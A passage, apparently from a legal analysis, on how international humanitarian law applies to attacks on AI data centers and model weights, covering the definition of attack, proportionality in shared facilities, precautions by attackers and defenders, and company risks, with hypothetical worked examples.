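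Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had discussed the meaning of "attack". Twelve took a broad view, six took a restrictive one, and six left the matter open. Some statements are hard to classify. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE counts New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function, while Biggio and Kastelic think the phrase covers only permanent and irreversible loss. The United States said in 2016 that states should consider, among other things, whether the effects are kinetic and how serious they are, which does not commit it to either view.

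Israel supports its view by pointing out that radio jamming and economic sanctions have long been used in war without being called attacks. Ireland is mainly concerned that a strict reading might let an attacker disable a civilian electricity or banking network without applying the rules that protect civilians. The French test addresses both points fairly well. Jamming is not an attack because the radio works again once the jamming stops, but disabling a bank's systems so that they need rebuilding is an attack. In line with this test, France says that flooding a propaganda website with traffic is not an attack.

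For a model in daily use, the dispute about function can matter more than the dispute about data. If erasing the weights leaves the servers unable to answer requests until engineers reload them, France would consider the operation an attack on the servers, without having to decide whether the weights are objects. This reasoning doesn't cover a finished model that the company has stored but not yet released, because erasing it doesn't stop any system from working.

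### Four acts against an AI developer

To see where the views differ in practice, suppose the developer is a civilian company in a country at war and does no work for the armed forces. The enemy could steal its weights, erase them, sabotage its training or set fire to its servers.

| Act | Only physical damage counts | Loss of function also counts | Data are objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | No attack | No attack | Probably no attack |
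| Deleting the only copy | No attack | Unlawful attack if a service depended on it | Unlawful attack |
| Corrupting a training run | No attack unless physical harm is foreseeable | Unclear | Unlawful attack |
| Burning the servers | Unlawful attack | Unlawful attack | Unlawful attack, and the lost data are part of the damage |

**Copying the weights.** Germany, Costa Rica and the International Law Association group all hold that copying data is not an attack. Mačák, who wants broad protection for data, also doubts that misappropriation is harm. The company still has its file, and its servers still work. Yet theft could cost the company more than a fire, because a competitor that obtains the weights avoids the whole cost of training. The file is also easy to carry. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Backups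 don't remedy a theft, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

The views differ most when the enemy deletes the only copy of a civilian model's weights. If data are objects, the enemy has destroyed a civilian object, and no military benefit to its other operations can excuse that. If only physical damage counts, the targeting rules don't apply. The United States has said that even a cyber operation below the level of an attack may seize or destroy enemy property only if this is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". Erasing a chatbot to embarrass its maker would fail that test if weights are property, but most of the first group of Tallinn experts thought that data, strictly speaking, were not property either.

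A backup reduces the loss from three months of training to perhaps six hours without service. France and Israel would still disagree about whether the operation was an attack, because France considers it sufficient that the company has to reload the model, while Israel considers that irrelevant.

If data are objects, Alcala and Nasu's doubt about stored files applies to weights that an army uses. A file that the army can restore within minutes may then remain a civilian object in law just because the army has another copy. A state that denies that data are objects avoids this problem.

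An attacker could corrupt a training run by secretly altering the training data or the weights so that the model turns out badly. Mačák counts alteration as harm, so on his view this is an attack on a civilian object. States that count loss of function as damage may disagree about this case. Germany includes harmful effects on information that a system stores or processes, which clearly covers a corrupted run. The French test is whether the equipment still provides its service, and a sabotaged cluster keeps calculating at full speed, though its results are useless.

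Even Israel and Denmark would treat an operation against a model's weights as an attack if the attacker expected it to cause physical harm, for example because the company was training the model to control valves in a chemical plant. Israel requires an adequate causal connection, so a vague possibility of someone later using a faulty model dangerously would not be enough.

Backups protect the company only if it discovers the sabotage. If it notices on day 60 and its last clean copy dates from day 20, it loses 40 days of work. If it never notices, every later backup contains the fault.

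Everyone agrees that burning the servers is an attack, and because the company is civilian, the attack is unlawful. Whether data is an object becomes important if part of the building is a military objective, as Hall B is on the invented campus. Biggio and Kastelic work through a similar case, in which malware sets fire to two data centers, one running military simulations and the other holding social security data. On the restrictive view, an attacker weighing the expected civilian damage counts only the buildings and machines, while on the broad view it must also count the social security data. The two calculations are nearly the same if the government keeps a current copy of that data elsewhere.

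If data are objects, an attacker may also have to choose a different target. Biggio and Kastelic think that if erasing the army's weights would bring a similar military advantage to burning the hall, the attacker may have to erase the weights, since this would endanger fewer civilians and civilian objects. Whether the advantage is similar again depends on backups. An army with no other copy might need months to train a new model, so erasing the weights could hurt it more than losing the hall. If it had a good backup, it would be running the model again the same day after an erasure, whereas a fire would also deprive it of the chips.

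## How much civilian loss may an attack on a shared data center cause?

Even an attack on a lawful target must not cause excessive civilian harm, but no treaty defines how much harm is excessive. Lawyers also disagree about which losses an attacker must count. When an army shares a data center with the public, the lawfulness of an attack can depend on which losses are counted.

### How much of the site becomes a target

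*Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt 2024) reports on a workshop at the US Naval War College, where academics and military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain discussed hypothetical cases. In one, an army had exclusive use of a terminal at a civilian airport. The participants thought a civilian terminal in a separate building would stay civilian because it was "clearly separated and distinct" from the army's. By the same test, a data hall that serves only civilians would keep its protection even if the army used all of the hall next door.

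The participants disagreed about whether an army terminal that is part of a larger building makes the whole building a military objective. Most thought it does, even if the attacker knows exactly where the terminal is and has a weapon that could hit it alone. A minority thought that such an attacker must treat the rest of the building as civilian. Schmitt shares the minority view and had set it out in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021), after Israel destroyed a shared tower in Gaza.

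The minority view holds armies with precise weapons to a higher standard than armies without them, which is one objection to it. But the duty to take feasible precautions already has this effect, since a better-equipped army can take more precautions.

The majority view oddly makes the legal status of a large AI site depend on its building layout. If the company had built the hypothetical campus's three halls under one roof, the army's use of part of the building would make all of it a military objective, including the 150 megawatts of capacity used only to train a commercial model.

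Cloud software makes the target even harder to define. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?*, the Swedish army captain Sävland (2026) imagines a brigade that traces an enemy's targeting service to a commercial cloud, where the calculations can move between physical servers. The staff can't tell whether they have found one server, several servers or a whole data center. Sävland also cites a 2026 statement by the ICRC that says "specific servers" or data centers may do military work and calls for a case-by-case assessment. If the military work moves every few minutes, there may be no part an attacker could single out, in which case the minority view leads to the same result as the majority view.

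### Do the public's servers count as a loss?

Once the whole building is a military objective, the attacker must determine whether destroying its civilian parts counts as civilian harm. The best-known dispute concerns the Al-Jalaa Tower, a 12-story building in Gaza with apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel destroyed it in May 2021 and said it contained Hamas military assets. According to Articles of War's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, Israel considered the entire structure a military objective and therefore excluded the civilian offices from its proportionality analysis. Some other militaries take the same approach, but the ICRC does not.

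In their March analysis for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt also attribute Israel's view to the United States, at least for objects that an attacker can't hit in part without damaging the rest. They conclude that if the Amazon sites had served American operations, under this view Iran could lawfully have attacked them "regardless of any damage to servers storing purely civilian data". It would still have had to count harm to people inside the buildings and to any civilian objects nearby.

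The textual argument for this view is that the proportionality rule covers "damage to civilian objects", and a military objective is by definition not a civilian object. An army that follows this reading may still spare the civilian parts as a matter of policy. Israeli commanders say they try to do this, and according to Schmitt, Denmark's military manual treats it purely as policy.

Critics reply that a commander could then ignore nearly everything a building does for civilians once it serves even a minor military purpose. In *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin give the example of a block of 30 apartments, one of which stores weapons. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker counts the residents it expects to kill but not the loss of the other 29 homes.

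Suppose a data center hall contains 1,000 racks. The army rents 50, civilian customers rent the other 950, and any bomb that hits the hall will burn them all. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker counts none of the 950 civilian racks as civilian loss. Klonowska and Schmitt take the ICRC's view to cover servers the attacker can identify as dedicated solely to civilian use, so on that view the attacker counts all 950 if it can identify them as such.

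But suppose the operator spreads the army's work thinly across all 1,000 racks. No rack would then be solely civilian, so the ICRC's view, as Klonowska and Schmitt describe it, might not cover any of them. An operator could remove the difference between the two views overnight by changing how its software assigns work, even though a fire would harm the public as much as before.

For separate racks, the ICRC has the better argument. Klonowska and Schmitt reason that servers are part of the building because they are probably fixed to it and networked. But a technician can unplug and remove a server, unlike an apartment, and in many data centers the customers own their machines. A civilian customer's rack is more like the letters in an occupied post office, which Mačák counts as incidental damage when an army destroys the building. The American and Israeli reading is more convincing for a single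 pool of machines that the army and the public share, because each machine serves the army.

### Deaths and injuries away from the site

An attack can also cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage far from the explosion. Lawyers call such indirect harm "reverberating effects". According to Just Security's July analysis, cutting electricity may interrupt hospital care, water purification and sewage treatment, and the attacker must count any resulting death, injury, illness or damage that it could reasonably foresee.

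Schmitt, who wrote that analysis, considers it beyond dispute that an attacker must consider effects beyond the immediate blast, but finds the limits of this duty unclear. In 2024 he wrote more cautiously that there was no universal consensus on indirect effects. States have mostly moved towards counting them. By May 2025, 88 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which commits them to take reasonably foreseeable indirect effects into account.

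The Pentagon's law of war manual excludes "remote" harms from the civilian harm an attacker must weigh, partly on the grounds that they are hard to predict and that the party controlling the civilians has the primary responsibility for protecting them. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the manual counts a hospital's loss of power after an attack on the plant that supplies it, but not the loss of jobs after an attack on a tank factory. So even on the American view, an attacker should count patients who will die because a hospital loses the data center that runs its intensive care monitors. The attacker need not count the effects on the health of workers who lose their jobs because their employer's website is down.

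Harm is harder to foresee with a data center than with a power station. A planner can often find out which hospitals a power line supplies, but Klonowska and Schmitt note that information about the services in a particular data center is seldom available. The attacker still may not assume that there will be no harm. In the ICRC's view, the attacker must do everything feasible to obtain the information needed for a meaningful assessment. Company status pages and reports of earlier outages would be an obvious place to start.

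### When a service stops

Everyone agrees that inconvenience doesn't count in the proportionality assessment. Much of what civilians suffered in 2026 seems to have been inconvenience. Klonowska and Schmitt would exclude the banking problems in Dubai after the strikes on Amazon data centers, unless those problems eventually had physical consequences, such as severe hunger.

An attacker therefore has to consider how long an outage will last and what alternatives people have. If card payments fail for an afternoon, most people can wait or use cash, but if the failure lasts three weeks in a city where few people have cash, some may go without food or medicine. The three Yandex sites will reportedly take months to repair (RFE/RL, *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*). Some services may have come back sooner, because a company can move some work elsewhere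 long before it repairs a building.

Similarly, a failed taxi order is normally an inconvenience, even when it happens to thousands of people at once. But if an ambulance service depends on the same maps and dispatch software, delays could kill patients, and the attacker must count those deaths if it could foresee them.

The most serious health example from the Yandex strikes is the trouble with glucose monitoring that Meduza reported. A person with diabetes may be in real danger if no alarm sounds when their blood sugar falls overnight, while someone who notices the fault and does a finger-prick test is mostly inconvenienced. Anyone planning a strike on a similar Russian site now has reason to find out how many patients depend on it and whether their devices work offline.

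The Naval War College participants made much the same distinction about a television station that an armed group used to incite civilians to interfere with military operations. The station was also part of the emergency notification system. According to Schmitt, the attacker had to consider the danger to people who would miss emergency warnings, and whether they had another source, but not the loss of the station's ordinary programs. By this reasoning, an attacker planning to strike a data center that carries air raid alerts must count the people likely to die without them, but may ignore the loss of a streaming service in the same building.

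The law is less settled when a service stops for a long time without physically harming anyone. Klonowska and Schmitt consider it an open question whether loss of function alone can ever count as civilian loss. Suppose an attack on a data center leaves 500 computers at a tax office in another city intact but useless for a month. Israel's position on cyber operations would suggest that the computers have not been damaged, while France's broader position would suggest that the attacker has damaged 500 civilian objects. Neither government wrote its position with this situation in mind.

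Military guidance sometimes goes further than the law. A 2021 NATO handbook lists "disruption in financial services" among the secondary effects that people choosing targets should keep in mind. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't determine what an attacker must count under the proportionality rule.

### Smoke, batteries and diesel

A fire at a data center can also harm people who never use its services. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October 2026 and notes that coverage of recent attacks has focused on lost services and resilience. The pollution risks are poorly understood, although many of the sites are in populated areas.

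The main hazards are similar to those of other industrial fires. Burning lithium-ion batteries can release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, which damages the lungs. Diesel stored for backup generators can leak and contaminate soil and drinking water, and the quantities may be large. Running the invented campus's 50-megawatt Hall C for two days takes 2.4 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 650,000 liters of diesel at 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour.

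If the smoke makes residents ill, the attacker should count them as injured on either view of the building. If diesel ruins a farmer's well, that is damage to a civilian object. Additional Protocol I separately prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions to violate that ban, and damage from a single data center fire rarely would, so the ordinary proportionality rule matters more in practice.

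Data centers often keep their batteries and fuel outside the server halls, sometimes in separate buildings. Wind direction and the distance to the nearest homes may therefore affect the expected harm more than the number of servers does. An attacker that counts only people inside the fence will underestimate the harm if a housing estate is 300 meters downwind.

### What American strikes on shared targets show

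Hathaway and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how an army deals with such targets in practice. They studied the American-led air campaign against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, starting with 9,611 entries in the coalition's press releases from October 2014 to the end of 2018. The entries listed 32,376 targets, which the team sorted into one purely military category and 14 "dual-use" ones, such as water, electricity, housing, and media and telecommunications.

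They checked the press releases against more than 1,300 of the military's own civilian casualty assessments, which Khan had obtained through a lawsuit, and more than 190 strike videos. Khan, an investigative journalist, had visited many of the sites. Revkin, who teaches law and political science, had interviewed local officials and worked with Iraqi researchers on a survey of 1,458 Mosul residents.

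Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most frequent targets, but the press releases also listed many dual-use targets. In Mosul, the most common dual-use targets were vehicles, followed by transport infrastructure, including all five of the city's main bridges, and then residential buildings. Medical facilities, schools and religious sites never appeared in the press releases, although reporting on the ground showed that the coalition had hit all three.

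The coalition tended to describe a target only by its military use. In December 2015 it published a video of a strike on what it called a car bomb factory. The site was the main water treatment plant in Qayyarah, in northern Iraq. ISIS had stored explosives there, but the plant was still treating water. The coalition first denied hitting the plant, because the nearest strike in its logs that day was more than 600 meters away. It had struck the compound three times and put the plant out of action.

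There is reason to be wary when a defense ministry describes a data center only as a place that processes intelligence, because the description may be accurate and still leave out the hospital records on the next rack. The coalition's own records were often poor, which suggests that an army may not know what civilians will lose in an attack.

The study is limited as evidence about data centers because it concerns one coalition fighting an armed group that had taken over cities, and it has no separate category for data centers. Its categories are also very broad, counting vehicles and terrain as dual-use alongside hospitals, so the total number of dual-use targets is a poor measure of how much harm the strikes did. The cases the team investigated on the ground are more informative.

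In one of them, from January 2017, the coalition was watching a building in west Mosul that it believed only ISIS used, when three children appeared on the roof. It reassessed the building as a weapons factory that civilians also used and decided that destroying it was worth the children's possible deaths. Khan's reporting later showed that the building was a family home. No proportionality rule could have corrected that mistake, because the coalition weighed the children's lives against a military advantage that didn't exist.

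### Should armies have to count more?

Hathaway and Revkin propose three clarifications of the law. First, armies would have to count the harm to civilians from losing the use of a shared object, as well as the people they expect to kill. Second, they would have to stop attacking objects that only help to pay for a war. Third, they would have to consider reverberating effects and "cumulative harm", which builds up over many attacks. Hathaway and Revkin think this is already the best reading of the law, but they want states and the ICRC to say so because powerful states disagree.

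The first proposal would close the gap that opens when an operator mixes civilian and military work on the same machines. The attacker would have to count the harm to civilians from losing the service, even if no server was solely civilian. However, the Protocol's wording is an obstacle because it lists death, injury and damage but not loss of use. Schmitt accordingly writes that interference with services matters only when it comes with one of those harms. Hathaway and Revkin's proposal is attractive as a reform but less convincing as a description of what states have already accepted.

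A war crimes judgment briefly supported their position. In 1993 Croatian forces destroyed the Old Bridge in Mostar, which their enemy was using. The trial judges considered the bridge a military objective but found the attack disproportionate, partly because it cut off Muslim residents on one bank from food and medical supplies. In 2017 the appeals judges overturned that finding on grounds of military necessity. Hathaway and Revkin cite criticism that the appeals judges did not deal properly with proportionality, but the reversal still leaves the trial judgment a weak precedent.

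Critics say that counting reverberating effects is too much to expect of commanders. An officer about to bomb a power plant may not know whether the local hospital has a generator, or how many of its patients are in intensive care. Ian Henderson and Kate Reece, two of the critics the article answers, also point out that somebody may restore a service before anyone is hurt.

Hathaway and Revkin reply that armies plan many strikes well in advance, that earlier wars have shown what happens when water or electricity fails, and that modelling tools are improving. The first point applies well to data centers, which don't move and which an attacker will often have studied for weeks. The second is weaker, because armies had rarely attacked data centers before 2026, but the evidence will improve as investigators document what this year's strikes did to civilians.

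Cumulative harm could be especially important in attacks on cloud computing. Suppose a hospital keeps copies of its records in three data centers. Destroying one or two of them does the hospital no harm, but destroying the third could kill patients. An attacker that assesses each strike separately will find no harm to the hospital until the last. If it plans to destroy all three in one night, it should count the expected harm to patients before the first strike. An attacker that counts the combined military advantage of several strikes should also count their combined harm to civilians.

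### A strike on Hall B

Hall B on the hypothetical campus uses 95 megawatts for the public and 5 for the army's target recognition. A second campus can take over the army's work within six hours. Suppose the army has its own racks, but they stand among the public's, so any missile would destroy the whole hall. The attacker knows this and plans to strike at night. At 1.5 kilowatts and $30,000 per chip, the public's part of the hall holds about 63,000 chips worth $1.9 billion.

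An ambulance service also relies on Hall B to sort emergency calls, and it will need ten hours to switch to another system. It expects 3,000 calls in that time, and an earlier outage led to about one extra death per 1,000 calls. The attacker therefore expects about three extra deaths.

| Expected harm | Estimate | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night staff killed | 4 | Counts | Counts |
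| Patients who die because of delayed ambulances | 3 | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Residents injured by smoke | 20 | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to Hall A next door | $50 million | Counts | Counts |
| The public's servers in Hall B | $1.9 billion | Does not count | Counts |
| A chatbot unavailable to 4 million users for three days | No physical harm | Does not count | Does not count as mere inconvenience |

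The military advantage of attacking the data center depends on the timing of the strike. On the first night of an offensive, the army's system would find 30 targets an hour, while analysts working without it would find ten. If a strike disabled the system for six hours, the army would find 120 fewer targets. In a quiet week, the system would find 12 an hour and the analysts still ten, so after the same strike the army would find only 12 fewer.

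To compare these quantities, the attacker has to weight them, at least roughly. Suppose a commander gives one point to each target that the enemy army fails to find, ten to each civilian death, and one to each injury and each $10 million of damage. Schmitt describes "excessive" as a "significant imbalance" between harm and advantage, so suppose the commander treats harm as excessive when it is more than twice the advantage.

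On the American and Israeli view, the harm comes to 95 points: 70 for the deaths, 20 for the injuries and 5 for Hall A. On the ICRC's view, the public's servers add 190 points, for a total of 285. On the first night of the offensive, the advantage is 120 points, so the strike is lawful on the American and Israeli view but excessive on the ICRC's. In the quiet week, the advantage is 12 points, so the strike is excessive on both views.

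If the army's racks were in a separate room that the attacker could hit alone, Schmitt's minority view would give the same total as the ICRC's for a strike on the whole hall, because the rest of the hall would be civilian. The attacker would also have to consider a smaller strike as a precaution. If the operator instead spread the army's work across every rack, the ICRC total might return to 95. Hathaway and Revkin would then want to count the public's loss of the service as well, but they don't say how much to add.

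The weights matter as much as the legal view. If the commander assigns one point to each $100 million of damage instead of each $10 million, the ICRC total falls from 285 to about 110, and the strike on the first night becomes lawful on both views. If the commander assigns 40 points to each death instead of ten, the total on the American and Israeli view rises to 305, and the strike becomes excessive on both views.

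The law doesn't set how many servers are worth as much as a life, or how many undetected artillery positions could justify the death of a technician, so none of these weights is the correct one. Nor does it require commanders to use points or to put the limit at twice the advantage. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor wrote that proportionality "is more easily stated than applied in practice". A court could condemn the strike in the quiet week under all the weights used here, but conscientious judges could disagree about the strike on the first night.

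## What must attackers, governments and companies do to spare civilians?

Attackers and defenders can both do a lot in advance to reduce the harm from a strike like the one on Hall B. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the attacker's duties, which lawyers call active precautions, and Article 58 sets out the defender's, which they call passive precautions. According to *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (Jensen, 2017), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found both articles to be customary law, partly because no state seemed to contest them. On that view, they also bind the United States, Israel and Iran.

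### Checking a target with secret tenants

Article 57 requires an attacker to do "everything feasible" to verify that its target is a military objective. Quéguiner (2006) explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the attacker must use the best means reasonably available to it, but need not own sophisticated surveillance equipment. If the attacker has doubts, it must look for more information.

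Britain defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. When a data center's tenants are secret, an attacker that can't find out whether an army uses the building must presume that its use is civilian and hold off. An attacker that knows about the army but not the other customers may still be able to attack, provided it has made a serious effort to find out who they are and what they would lose.

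Attackers will usually have time for that effort, since data centers don't move. Quéguiner cites findings that American forces in Iraq in 2003 assessed civilian harm fairly well for planned targets, but often badly for targets that appeared suddenly. Attackers can also choose to rush. In an article for ICT4Peace, Buzatu warns that AI recommendations in compressed workflows leave less room for human judgment.

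If time passes between the decision to attack and the attack itself, the attacker must update its information. An army can move its computing work out of a data center quickly, so for a cloud site this may mean checking again in the final hour. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they were bombing in Yugoslavia was military. They paused for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and stopped the attacks when they learned that the convoy also included civilian vehicles. A pilot can't see whether an army has stopped using a data hall, so the attacker would have to check through intercepted traffic or a source inside the company.

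### Choosing the time, the weapon and the target

Attackers can reduce harm by choosing when to strike. During the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. A data center never closes, but it may have fewer staff at night. However, a patient with diabetes may be relying on an overnight alarm that runs through the site, so planners need to know what the servers do before they assume that a night attack is safer.

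If several targets would give a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of an attacker who could cut telephone lines at vital points far from any town instead of attacking the telephone exchange. An attacker might likewise cut an army's dedicated fiber cable in open country instead of bombing the data hall it serves. The advantage would be similar only if the army had no other route for its data and couldn't repair the cable quickly.

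According to Quéguiner, states have no duty to buy precise weapons, but must use those they have when practically possible. The same reasoning should apply to cyber operations. In their March analysis for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that an attacker could use a cyber operation to cut the army's access to its data or disable particular servers. They base this on the view that damage to the civilian parts of a shared building counts as civilian harm. Even on the American and Israeli view, however, an attacker would have to consider a cyber operation to spare the people in the building.

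An attacker should have to choose a reversible cyber operation if it has one ready and expects the operation to bring a similar military advantage with less harm to civilians. The attacker can't assume the harm will be less, since malicious software can spread to a hospital's systems.

In the Hall B example, a missile strike on the first night of the offensive would deprive the army of 120 targets over six hours and would be expected to kill seven civilians. A cyber operation that blocked the army's target recognition for the same six hours would have the same effect that night, probably without killing anyone. If the cyber operation failed, the attacker could still use a missile. Suppose the attacker learned of the failure after half an hour, and the army had begun its six-hour transfer at the first sign of trouble. A missile would then still interrupt the system for five and a half hours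 and deprive the army of 110 targets.

That small difference would not normally justify firing the missile without trying the other option first. It might if a failed attempt would alert the air defenses, or if the attacker also needed to destroy the army's chips so that they could not be used for the rest of the war.

A state that counts only operations causing physical damage as attacks would not apply most of Article 57 to a cyber operation that causes none. The duty of constant care would still apply, and CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* notes that this duty generally becomes more demanding as the risk to civilians rises. If the state plans to bomb the site, it must still consider the cyber option, because bombing is an attack under any definition.

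### Warning the people inside

Attackers must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. The usual reason not to warn is the need for surprise. Whether an attack on a data center needs surprise depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to interrupt a military computing service immediately, a warning may let the army move the work elsewhere. If the goal is to destroy the chips, an hour's notice would give the staff time to leave but not to remove more than a few chips, although it might also bring more air defenses.

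Quéguiner thinks a general warning about types of target can be enough, but that a more specific one may be needed for infrastructure that provides an essential public service and almost always has civilians working in it. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might attack Serbian state television. It attacked on 23 April, and by then the threat no longer seemed credible. The Iranian news agency's list of about 30 technology sites had a similar weakness, because staff could not tell from it when to leave.

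A warning also doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target, and people who stay behind remain civilians.

### Do the defender's duties begin in peacetime?

Article 58 gives states three duties, each "to the maximum extent feasible". They must try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives. They must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. They must also take other necessary precautions, such as building shelters and organizing firefighting.

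In *Data Centers at War*, an October 2026 article on the defender's duty, Klonowska and Schmitt warn that peacetime decisions about where data centers are built and how states protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. This is hard to dispute in practice, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can break the law by making such a decision badly while still at peace.

Quéguiner thinks the duty not to place fixed military objectives near dense populations applies in peace and war alike. Grigaitė (2026) is more cautious in *Before the fighting begins*, arguing that the principle of precaution should inform the choice of site, although the law sets no minimum distance. She examines a new military training area in Lithuania, for which the government compared seven sites and considered how many people lived within each. Its explanatory note gave no population figures for the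 surrounding area and did not mention nearby power, water or medical facilities. An assessment for a data center could easily have the same gap, even though smoke from a battery fire can spread beyond the site.

The main obstacle to a strict peacetime duty is the wording of Article 58, which is addressed to "the Parties to the conflict". The ICRC's 1987 commentary concedes this, even though it says that states should take some of these measures in peacetime. Several states also worried about the burden when they negotiated the Protocol. France objected that, because its population was so dense, the rule might leave it unable to defend its territory, and Switzerland pointed out that most of its people live in the valleys where any fighting would take place. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks went further in 1990 and wrote that Article 58's provisions "are not obligatory".

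Parks's view is difficult to reconcile with the tribunal's finding that Article 58 is customary law. Still, a state at peace probably doesn't violate the article the day it approves a badly placed building. The duty probably binds only once a conflict begins, but a sensible government prepares for it in peacetime because it can't move a building after the fighting starts.

This dispute matters less for data centers than for barracks. A commercial data hall in a suburb may become a military objective only when an army moves its work in. If that happens during a war, Article 58 clearly applies. An army that moved its work in before the war can often move it out when war begins, provided it planned for another site in peacetime.

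### Keeping military computing apart

The most thorough passive precaution in Klonowska and Schmitt's March analysis is for armed forces to stay out of data centers that serve civilians. South Korea, for example, keeps sensitive defense documents and operational plans at a central site, the Defense Integrated Data Center. According to Just Security, North Korean attacks on it did not affect civilian data or services. But those were cyberattacks, so they tested the separation of networks more than the separation of buildings.

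The cost of a dedicated site depends on how much computing the army needs. Moving the army's work out of Hall B would take about $100 million of chips, plus a building. The chips would be worth about a twentieth as much as the civilian servers that the army's presence exposes to attack. But an army that buys enough capacity for the worst night of a war will leave much of it idle the rest of the time, an expense that shared clouds avoid. Israel argues that large technology companies also provide advanced chips and storage that it could not get from state-owned centers alone.

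Armies also dislike dedicated sites because an enemy can attack them with fewer legal constraints, though they say this less openly. If the army's racks stood alone in a remote building with four night staff, the expected harm in the earlier points example would fall from 285 on the ICRC's view to 40, and the strike on the first night would be clearly lawful. Military success is relevant to what is feasible, but an army can't reasonably count the loss of its civilian neighbors as a military disadvantage, because the rule exists to separate it from them.

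A cheaper option is to use separate buildings or units supplied by a commercial company. Amazon makes modular data centers for the Pentagon that can be deployed where there is little infrastructure. These keep military work physically apart from civilian customers, though a few modules can't replace a frontier AI site. Separate halls on one campus are less reliable. Even a hall that serves only the army would need its own power supply, because an attack on a substation it shares with civilian halls could cut off their power too.

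Software partitions between customers on the same machines give even less protection, because a missile that destroys a machine destroys it for every customer. Partitions may help to contain a cyber operation.

If an army can't separate its work from civilian work, Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that it at least avoid centers that handle critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. This may require little more than changing where the provider runs each customer's work. It would protect patients, but not the ordinary businesses whose work remains in the building. The provider also has to know which customers are critical, which is difficult when a hospital buys its software from a company that rents servers from somebody else.

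Governments can also make civilian services less dependent on any one site. If regular drills let the ambulance service switch away from Hall B in one hour instead of ten, the expected extra deaths would fall from three to 0.3, even if the army moved no servers.

Jensen wrote in 2013 that separating military from civilian computing was almost impossible and that many militaries were doing the opposite. The South Korean and Amazon examples show that separation is possible for at least some work. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation. A general requirement would go beyond current law, but a government that has spare dedicated capacity and still puts its targeting system beside hospital records would struggle to claim that separation was not feasible.

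### When the defender doesn't take precautions

Under the express terms of Article 51(8) of the Protocol, a defender's failure does not release the attacker from its own duties. If an army hides its target-recognition system among hospital servers, the enemy must still verify the target, look for a less harmful method and call off a disproportionate attack. The servers doing the army's work don't gain immunity, because that would give every army a reason to put military systems in hospitals.

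The British military manual lets an attacker consider the enemy's unlawful use of human shields when judging proportionality, and Quéguiner considers this appropriate. The same allowance would be harder to justify for a data center that an army shares with civilian users such as hospitals. Patients don't choose where a hospital's software runs, and the army's misconduct doesn't make their deaths a smaller loss.

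Using civilians as shields is also a war crime, whereas failing to take the precautions in Article 58 is not. The ban on shields refers to the presence and movements of people, so an army that only mixes its files with civilian ones probably violates Article 58 at most. Jensen wants defenders who neglect feasible precautions to be held criminally responsible. That might make governments take Article 58 more seriously, but prosecutors would first need a much clearer idea of what it requires.

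### What companies and their employees risk

When a company takes on military work, the building where it does that work may lose its protection from attack, but the company's employees do not become targets as a result. Under the Protocol, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An enemy may therefore be entitled to bomb a data hall, but it must count the technicians inside as civilians when it assesses the expected harm, and it may not target them at home.

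UNIDIR raises the possibility that running a shared data center could amount to direct participation in hostilities but does not settle the question. Quéguiner doubts that voluntary human shields participate directly if that means posing a direct and immediate threat to the enemy. By that standard, a technician who replaces a failed cooling fan does not participate directly, even if the army's model runs on the server. An engineer who operates the model during a battle and passes targets to the artillery probably does. The case of an engineer who spends the night retraining the model for the next morning's attack is less clear.

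UNIDIR expects armed forces to need more civilian engineers at or near the front. An employer that agrees to send engineers there should at least tell them that their legal protection may depend on which tasks they accept.

The financial risks extend to companies with no military customers. According to SMEX, the British operator Pure DC paused its investments in the Middle East after one of its sites in the UAE was damaged. *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady et al., 2026) warns technology companies that their risks in conflict zones now include becoming targets and facing legal liability.

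UNIDIR says technology companies that supply armed forces should assess these risks, as large defense contractors may already do, and should agree with governments on who is responsible for which protective measures. It has also started work with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that provide military AI. These steps should help, but they don't transfer the state's Article 58 duties to companies.

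SMEX wants governments, operators and tenants to build a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses and to be open about what happens inside data centers. Its position that data centers should not be lawful targets at all goes beyond existing law, but its advice on separation fits Article 58. Many operators only rent out space and power, so they would need contracts that require tenants to disclose military work.

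Openness about military customers is harder to achieve. If a company with ten halls announces that nine have no military customers, it helps protect those nine but also reveals to the enemy that the tenth serves the military. A government may forbid the announcement for that reason, and the tenth hall's civilian customers may then never learn that they share it with the military.

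## Could the special protection of dams and nuclear plants cover AI data centers?

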